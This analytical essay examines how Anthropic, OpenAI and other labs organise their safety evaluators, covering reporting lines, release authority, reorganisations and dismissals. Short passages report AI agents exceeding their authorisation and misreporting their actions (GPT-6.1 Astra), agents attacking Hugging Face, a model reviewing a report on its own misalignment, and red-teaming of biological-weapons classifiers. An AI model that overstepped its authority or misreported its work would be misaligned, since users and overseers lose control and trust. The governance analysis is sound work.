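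Red-teaming involves both staff and outsiders. Anthropic offers rewards, known as bug bounties, for finding ways around its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. It has also built an automated system to do the same work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a comparison between that system and the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September. The goal was for the system to at least match the combined ability of all the participants, and Anthropic considers that it met this goal in October. Its own staff built the system, set the goal and judged the result. Bounty hunters earn money by breaking the classifiers and lose nothing if a launch is late, so there is a case for keeping them even if the automated system finds more.

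### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and handles reports of violations. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the job from Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer. The current policy does not name the holder. McCandlish wrote in November 2026 that he leads "much of our safety work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

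A senior scientist serving as RSO understands the models and has the standing to stop a launch, but may also help to lead the research and then judge whether its results are safe. Anthropic limits this conflict by letting staff send complaints to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board must also approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Trust.

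The power to interpret the policy matters most when a threshold is hard to measure, as with the one for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one year for reasons that plausibly include automation. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a single year.

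In July Anthropic added that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If other obstacles would have cut the yearly gain from 9 to 3, but help from AI kept it at 9, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because there would be good reason to expect the trend to continue at the same pace. That argument is reasonable, but the chief executive and the RSO both propose such changes and approve the report on whether the company has crossed the threshold. After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted NASA to keep those two powers separate.

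Outsiders have already disagreed with Anthropic about this threshold. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it believed this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's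 research.

The difference could affect who checks the next Risk Report. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automation threshold. Read literally, the policy doesn't require a review based on a forecast about the whole company until Anthropic applies that forecast to a particular model. The Trust can ask for a review anyway, a power it gained in April along with the power to approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes).

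### What an evaluator at Anthropic can do if she disagrees

Suppose an evaluator thinks a Risk Report understates a biological danger, and the executives approve it over her objection. The board and the Trust will receive her criticism. At least 200 employees will see the unredacted report, and some of them may take her side. (Until July, Anthropic promised the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance. It restricted access because the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive.)

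She can also file a complaint, anonymously if she prefers, and Anthropic promises to protect her from retaliation. But this channel is for breaches of the policy, and an executive may weigh the evidence badly without breaching it. The company's yearly outside review has the same limit, because it covers whether the company followed procedure and not whether its decisions were sound. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping its best answer. A reviewer who only checked that the evaluators had finished their tests could miss a fault like that.

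If the Trust asks for an outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their objections could easily arrive after a release. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's review but has not promised to. In an ordinary case, then, neither the evaluator nor the Trust has a procedure for blocking the executives' decision. The board could presumably instruct the chief executive to reverse it, as boards generally can, but the policy doesn't describe how.

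Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misaligned models in its August 2026 report before publication, with access to many of the company's internal messages, confidential documents and source code. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model finished in 24 minutes. Its review described the section as an honest and mostly faithful account of what the company believed, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because a mechanism for excluding data had failed several times. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that Mythos 5 was one of the two main models whose dangers the section assessed, so its overall verdict deserves little weight as an independent opinion, though people can check the specific faults it found.

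### The dropped pledge to pause

An evaluator's finding used to have a more definite effect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. By May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy allowed some delay. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

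In version 3, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risk acceptable whatever other companies did. It argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

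It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

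That leaves out the case where several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is Anthropic's stated reason for changing the policy. The first situation also looks unlikely at present, because OpenAI has released a model that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold differs from Anthropic's, but the release makes it hard to claim clear evidence that no other lab is near.

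The chief executive and the RSO can't approve the Risk Report alone if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies already create. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it too. This is the strongest check in the new policy, and it applies when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. But it depends on the executives admitting that the comparison with competitors played a major role. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they can still decide by themselves.

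Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the points at which executives, the board or the Trust can veto a major advance are among the policy's most important parts, but notes that Anthropic can change the text at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who lists the abandoned commitments among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

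Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it added a sentence saying so in April. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The Mythos delay is some evidence that the company will hold a model back without a rule requiring it to. The change still leaves evaluators with less power. Under the old pledge, they had to show that a model had crossed a threshold and that the safeguards weren't ready. Now they also have to persuade two executives that the danger outweighs the benefits of going ahead.

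### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The framework's second version dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On the same day, the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the baseline requirements of laws in California and the European Union. California requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under its law, and OpenAI has named the new document as that framework. The older one, which sets out the three bodies, is therefore mainly a voluntary public commitment. Anthropic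 also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group influences evaluation before testing starts by approving the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. This is shown in passages quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Evaluators test for the capabilities described in the threat models, and the group makes recommendations from the results. If a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deployment. At a Critical threshold, it also needs them during development, so a finding can affect the capability teams long before a release.

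The group's independence is hard to judge. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025 that the framework did not name its members, although a spokesperson identified its leader. A group of leaders from across the company could include people responsible for launching the model. They would know what a safeguard costs and how quickly their teams could build it, but would also have reasons to recommend a cheap one.

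The board committee is further from the product. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an oversight committee with the authority to delay launches, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is no longer a member. The committee can therefore stop a release that the leadership has approved, which the Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But, like any board committee, it needs someone inside the company to tell it when there is a reason to stop a release.

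Until July 2026, a single Preparedness team at OpenAI was responsible for much of the testing for catastrophic risks. OpenAI then split the work among existing teams, as part of a series of reorganisations of its safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that different senior people within those teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. The Next Web objects that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. The Safety Advisory Group could still combine the findings, but its members have other jobs, and they may only see the results that each risk's owner chooses to bring them.

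In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of a model because of its cyber capabilities. The company did not reveal who made the decision, according to the Next Web. It could have been the leadership acting on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, the leadership acting alone, or the board committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's evaluators or its executives slowed the work.

OpenAI also pays outside groups to test models, and sometimes to review its own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it by training it further. OpenAI ran the experiment itself because few organisations outside the big labs could, and asked outsiders to criticise the method. It changed the final training process in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the rest. Outsiders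 could learn a lot about how much influence evaluators have from a similar record of internal criticism.

Outside testers need OpenAI's approval before publishing work on its unreleased models, but their payment does not depend on their findings. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, OpenAI said it has the final say on what goes into its system cards.

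### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' safety policies and looked for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, evaluation schedules and conditions for halting development. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine, though METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. xAI had six. METR did not list it as having conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, or an evaluation schedule.

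The passages on thresholds that METR quotes reveal more about what these companies look for than about who looks:

- **Google DeepMind** defines critical capability levels by working out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need. It has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.
- **Meta** asks whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, it promises to stop development.
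- **Microsoft** rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical, and uses qualitative descriptions because they leave more flexibility.
- **xAI** names malicious use and loss of control as its two major risks, and describes numerical thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

Each approach leaves a lot of room for discretion. Meta has to decide whether other tools already offer the same help, and whether a risk can be fixed. Microsoft has to decide whether a model's help to an expert is "meaningful", which could move the model's rating from medium to high. xAI's use of numbers makes a result harder to dispute, but leaves more room to dispute whether the company has to use the test at all.

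None of this shows who writes the tests at these four companies, who recommends a release, or who can overrule that recommendation. Amazon's policy is more explicit about safeguards, making the development team responsible for applying them once a model crosses a critical threshold. The other companies may also have such rules, since METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies.

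In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI said it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test the model in question for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI said it had given several outside groups early versions of its o3 model to test, in at least one case for more than two weeks. Both companies have released many models since then.

### The six kinds of separation compared

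The table shows how the labs score on the six kinds of separation between evaluators and developers. "Partly" means that a published rule protects the evaluators to some extent. "Unclear" does not necessarily mean that a lab has no rule.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear: Anthropic mentions only "subject matter experts" | Unclear: The Next Web places risk owners in several teams | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
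| Reporting line | Partly: the board and Trust receive internal criticism, per Anthropic | Partly: a board committee without Altman oversees decisions, per Obsolete | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Budget and computing power | Partly: the RSO oversees resources, per Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pay and promotion | Unclear for staff; outside reviewers can have no financial interest, per Anthropic | Unclear for staff; outside testers' pay does not depend on results, per OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
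| Information | Partly: at least 200 staff see full Risk Reports, per Anthropic | Unclear for staff; outside testers get some early checkpoints, per OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Authority to stop a release | Partly: the RSO must approve, but evaluators have no veto, per Anthropic | No: the advisory group recommends and the leadership decides, per OpenAI | Unclear who decides; halting conditions exist, per METR | Unclear who decides; halting conditions exist, per METR | Unclear who decides; halting conditions exist, per METR | Unclear who decides; conditions exist for deployment only, per METR |

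Anthropic's higher score partly reflects how much it has published. A lab with stronger protections and a shorter policy would score lower in this table. Both companies have clearer rules about outsiders' financial interests than about their own employees' pay. Anthropic bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers from having close personal relationships with anyone who works there. It can't apply that standard to its own evaluation staff, but it could disclose whether their bonuses depend on launch dates.

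The two companies differ most in who holds formal power below the board. Anthropic's RSO both oversees the safety process and shares the final decision, so a worried RSO can refuse to approve a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, but if leadership rejects its call for stronger safeguards, the board committee has a specific disagreement between two bodies to examine. At Anthropic, if the RSO gives in to the chief executive before the report is final, the board may see no sign of the disagreement unless other staff have put their criticism in writing.

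### Division by risk area, by model and by function

The labs organise their policies mainly by risk area. Google DeepMind's policy covers five areas (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment), and Microsoft's covers three. OpenAI has also organised its staff this way since July, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity.

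Dividing the work this way can leave a danger outside every area. In December 2025 METR listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta. It isn't obvious whose job it would have been to report that a Meta model had shown a worrying ability to do AI research. Anthropic tries to cover the gaps by requiring each Risk Report to include an overall assessment as well as one for each threat. Its outside review can still be fragmented, because the company may give different sections to different reviewers as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. METR's review in November covered the section on automated research.

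Labs write their system cards by model, but the same evaluation staff may work on several models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 covers two models, and Anthropic allows its experts to analyse similar models together in a Risk Report. A separate evaluation department for each model would be wasteful when flagship models arrive every eight weeks and often resemble the previous one.

Anthropic and OpenAI divide red-teaming, safeguards and release decisions roughly by function. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system attacks classifiers, which can protect more than one model. The RSO and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group deal with one model after another. Both companies therefore combine specialists for each risk, shared groups for red-teaming and safeguards, and a small central body above them. Work on one risk rarely interferes with work on another, but every risk area needs the attention of the same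 few decision-makers shortly before a release.

### What the labs copy from one model to the next

The labs reuse methods from one model to the next more visibly than they reuse teams. OpenAI had experts probe ChatGPT Agent for biological dangers, then used the same kind of probing on GPT-5. Outside groups also test successive models with the same benchmarks, such as METR's time-horizon test and a virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Anthropic promises that its protections against biological and chemical misuse will be at least as strong as an earlier set, which gives its safeguards staff a design to start from.

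Clubic reports that when Anthropic first deployed models with its biological-weapons classifiers, in May 2025, an internal setting switched the classifiers off on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The setting also switched off the record of alerts, so anyone monitoring the alerts had no sign of the problem. The gap lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges from some 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later had another model search the traffic, and it flagged 1,197 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a few conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

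Anthropic found this fault itself and disclosed it in the August Risk Report, which is a point in favour of its internal review. It also raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible, and concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar undiscovered problems existed. The classifiers may have worked well in tests, but someone also needed to check, after each new deployment, that they were switched on wherever people used the models.

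Evaluation of AI research is the hardest unit to copy because its central definition is still changing. Anthropic revised the AI research threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed in May. After such a revision, evaluators can reuse their software and interview questions, but they may have to work out again which results would cross the threshold. For AI research, they also need the capability teams' help to find out how much of the company's progress came from AI and how much from new staff and more chips.

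## OpenAI's repeated reorganisation of its safety teams

Because evaluators need that help, a lab may decide to put them in the same organisation as the people who train its models. OpenAI did so in July 2026, after creating, moving or closing several safety teams over the previous two and a half years. Journalists have documented these changes better than those at any other lab, mainly because they obtained internal memos and many former employees have spoken publicly. People who resign and then talk to reporters are probably unhappier than those who stay, so their accounts warrant some caution.

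The table applies the six kinds of separation to each change.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Created Preparedness to assess catastrophic risks | Task: the assessments got their own team | Authority: the leadership decided on releases |
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment, which studied how to make AI smarter than humans safe | Task and computing power, for long-term research | Testing before release, which was Preparedness's job |
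| Mid-2024 | Moved Preparedness into the Safety Systems department | Reporting line | Task: Preparedness was still a team |
| October 2024 | Closed AGI Readiness, an advisory team | Task, for advice | Testing before release |
| By April 2025 | Spread preparedness work over several teams | Task | Authority |
| February 2026 | Closed Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission | Task, for internal advocacy | Testing before release |
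| July 2026 | Put the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | Reporting line | Authority |
| End of July 2026 | Gave each preparedness subject to a different senior person | Task | Authority |

Little is publicly known about how any of this affected evaluators' pay or their supply of chips.

### The teams up to early 2026

Only five of these eight changes directly involved the people who test models for catastrophic risks. The closed teams did very different work, though news reports often list them together, as Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* does. Superalignment was a research group with a separate task. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the month it closed, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received the computing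 power OpenAI had promised it.

Preparedness was closer to the release process. It initially covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned its head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him.

Around the same time, OpenAI moved Preparedness into Safety Systems, which Johannes Heidecke took over later in the year. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes Heidecke's work as covering preparedness evaluations, model alignment and rule-based reward systems, which train a model by scoring its answers against written rules. One manager was therefore responsible both for part of the training that shaped the models' behaviour and for the tests of how dangerous they were, although different people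 could still do the training and the testing.

Replacing Mądry may have mattered more than moving his team. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but it describes informal influence, which organisation charts don't show. If the former employee is right, OpenAI weakened its evaluators by reassigning one person, even though their task and formal powers stayed the same.

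OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, partly because of restrictions on publishing, and OpenAI absorbed his team into other departments. Two months earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and about the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. Both men were describing a loss of independence in what safety staff could say publicly. A list of reorganisations would not show such restrictions, because a lab can impose them without changing anyone's manager.

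By April 2025, Candela had also left his post to work on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, which made the recommendations.

The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which the spokesperson said would balance continuity with fresh views. But a chair who expects to return to an ordinary job at the company after a year has a reason to stay on good terms with managers she may soon work for. Another former employee told Obsolete that even insiders found it hard to learn what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, and who was working on it.

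In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as the new head of Preparedness. The same month, it became public that the company had closed its Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved elsewhere and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The team had existed since September 2024 to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gizmodo describes it as an apparent successor to Superalignment, but promoting the mission is very different from technical research on controlling AI, and even more different from deciding whether a model is safe to release. Closing the team removed an internal advocate for the mission, but hiring Scandinaro probably mattered more to the evaluators, because it gave catastrophic-risk work its own leader again.

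### Chen's reasons for merging safety and research

That arrangement lasted about five months. On 10 July 2026, Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

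Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo to staff, writing that faster model training and much shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He said in a statement to Wired that integrating safety with model development would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

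The coordination argument resembles Thompson's reasoning about work that goes back and forth between groups. If developers and evaluators report to different managers, a dispute about a late change has to go up to the lowest manager they share. When flagship models are eight weeks apart, waiting a week for that manager takes up an eighth of the schedule. Putting safety and research under the same vice president can shorten these disputes.

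Chen's point about an earlier role for evaluators is stronger as an argument about safety. Evaluators who learn during training that a model ignores its instructions can ask for different training. If they learn this two weeks before launch, they can usually only ask for a delay. Changing the training disrupts the lab less than delaying the launch, so the evaluators are more likely to get what they ask for.

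The invented figures used earlier to compare integrated and separate teams show how much timing would have to matter. The integrated team had an overall chance of 0.504 of getting the lab to deal with a danger. The separate team with developers' help had a 0.85 chance of finding the danger and a 0.95 chance of reporting it candidly, so it does worse if the chance that the lab acts in time falls below

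0.504 / (0.85 × 0.95) ≈ 0.62.

On these numbers, Chen is right if separation often makes findings arrive too late. If it causes only small delays, the separate team's candour outweighs them.

Critics objected to the new reporting line, in which the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a Substack essay, argues that this structure matters more than the exact number of safety leaders who have left. Chen's reason for the merger strengthens the objection. He leads research at a company that is training models faster, and the people who may need to ask for a slowdown now work for him. A disagreement that could have reached the chief executive or the board under a separate structure could now end with Chen or Glaese.

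Stan counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If so, the evaluators did not come from a fully independent department. The merger also left in place, at least on paper, the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership's final decision and the board committee's power to delay a launch. But those bodies depend on the safety teams for evidence, and a manager who decides how serious a finding is can influence what reaches them.

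Gizmodo's generous explanation for the repeated changes is that the industry is immature, so the points at which a lab needs safety checks may keep moving as it learns how to build its products. This fits the simulations in which managers keep reorganising because the links between departments keep changing. Gizmodo also says there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting its safety procedures to release products faster.

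In July 2026 the safety teams had to adjust while people around them were leaving or changing roles. Achiam resigned in the same week that Heidecke's departure became public, and Agarwal also left that month. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was taking permanent charge of the ChatGPT business after Fidji Simo stepped down. An evaluator with a concern about a launch might therefore have had both a new boss and a new executive to persuade. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were still in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

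### The dispute over whether Preparedness still exists

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its planned stock market listing. It also refers to "staff cuts", but The Next Web reported that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

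OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The Next Web updated its article on 18 August and noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive overseeing this work and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

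OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior people, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. They may partly disagree about what "team" means. The Financial Times has a good case if a team needs a head who does nothing else, because Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's description meets a looser definition, in which a team is a group of specialists who share a manager.

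In Simon's sense, the cybersecurity and biology leads would be a team if they worked more with each other than with the groups around them. They might meet every week, use the same standards and write a joint assessment of each model. Or they might spend nearly all their time in their own groups and send Jain separate reports, which would hardly make them a team. OpenAI's statement is compatible with either arrangement.

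The reporting line is clearer. If the July arrangement was still in force, each lead reported to Jain, Jain to Glaese, and Glaese to Chen. Jain could combine the findings on different risks, which partly answers The Next Web's objection that no single team has a complete view of them. But she is responsible for more than catastrophic risk. The leads could still miss a danger that combines biology and cybersecurity unless Jain, or someone else with enough time, looks for it.

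OpenAI spread its Preparedness work over several teams in 2025, then appointed Scandinaro to lead it in 2026. Scandinaro was at least the third person to lead Preparedness, and none of the three seems to have held the job for a full year. Frequent changes of leader make it harder for evaluators to build the standing that bank regulators consider necessary for effective challenge. They also leave fewer people who remember why the company chose a threshold or what it promised after an earlier test.

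### The Astra decisions

On 1 September, after the merger, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its framework. It released the model two days later. The designation is some evidence that safety staff who work under a research executive can deliver unwelcome news.

However, this is not a very demanding test. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, but it also advertises the model's capabilities. Developers have less reason to resist this rating than a finding that their model deceives its users. The rating did not stop the release, and nobody can say whether a separate team would have reached the same conclusion earlier.

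OpenAI gave up more with its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model because of safety problems found in testing. These were the weaknesses described above in how the model stayed within its authorisation and reported its actions to users. An integrated lab can evidently withhold a model, since OpenAI gave up a flagship launch while its rivals were releasing models and waited until November to replace Astra.

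The public accounts do not show who found the problems, who recommended the cancellation or whether anyone argued against it. The decision could have come from an evaluator whose early access made her persuasive, as Chen hoped, or equally from executives worried about publicity after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Product managers also had their own reasons to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports what it has done. A harder test of independence would be a danger that most customers would never notice, such as a small increase in the help a model gives to someone making a biological weapon.

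### Robinson's resignation

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models. He resigned around the beginning of October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson wrote that OpenAI takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He mainly criticises iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. In a passage quoted by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he attributes this approach to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can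 safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Robinson joined OpenAI before it created Preparedness, so he worked there through every change in the table. If he is right that the culture is the problem, it has persisted through several structures, and moving the evaluators again would do little good unless the leaders also changed how they treated deadlines. In April 2025, more than a year before the merger, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still rigorous and suggested that this description was unfair. If the report was accurate, the merger did not start the rush.

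But Robinson is one witness, and he had decided to leave. The newspapers that quoted his essay do not mention any test that OpenAI cut short or any finding that a manager softened. His account is good evidence that an experienced member of the safety staff found the pace unacceptable, but much weaker evidence about which reporting line would have helped.

His remedies have some relevance to how safety teams are organised. He wants AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields, and compares what they need with nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. A backup helps most when it does not fail for the same reason as the main system. If Chen's integrated teams are the main check, this is a reason to add a second group with a different manager and its own tests, but not to take safety staff out of model development.

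### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the time Robinson resigned. The three researchers published an open letter to members of the board, its Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They asked the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

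On 9 October OpenAI published a reply from its research leaders, which Financial Express reproduces in full. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They agreed with the letter that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

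The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. They also deny telling the news site The Information about new model designs that make it harder for people to follow a model's reasoning. Their accounts of what they did differ:

- **Wang** says OpenAI told her that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email inbox. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not do so. Her phone mixed the inbox with her own. She opened a sensitive email by mistake, she says, and told the executive immediately.
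- **Korbak** talked to outside safety evaluators during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, to build trust with them. According to the letter, he believed that OpenAI's policies and norms allowed this.
- **Balesni** was trying to address concerns about monitoring advanced models, which the letter says required a lot of contact with outsiders. It says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and had support from board members and executives.

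OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and has declined to argue the case in public, so outsiders cannot compare these accounts with the evidence from its investigation. A company must be able to dismiss employees who misuse confidential information, including safety staff. But managers could also enforce a real rule more strictly against a troublesome employee than against others. Nothing published so far shows which happened here.

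Research leaders defended the dismissals and wrote that they stood by "the decision to not continue their employment". Whoever made the decision, safety researchers at OpenAI do not seem to have a separate employer or protected status that would stop the research organisation from ending their employment. An evaluator there who is thinking about opposing a launch has to take that into account, even if her managers would never punish her for opposing it.

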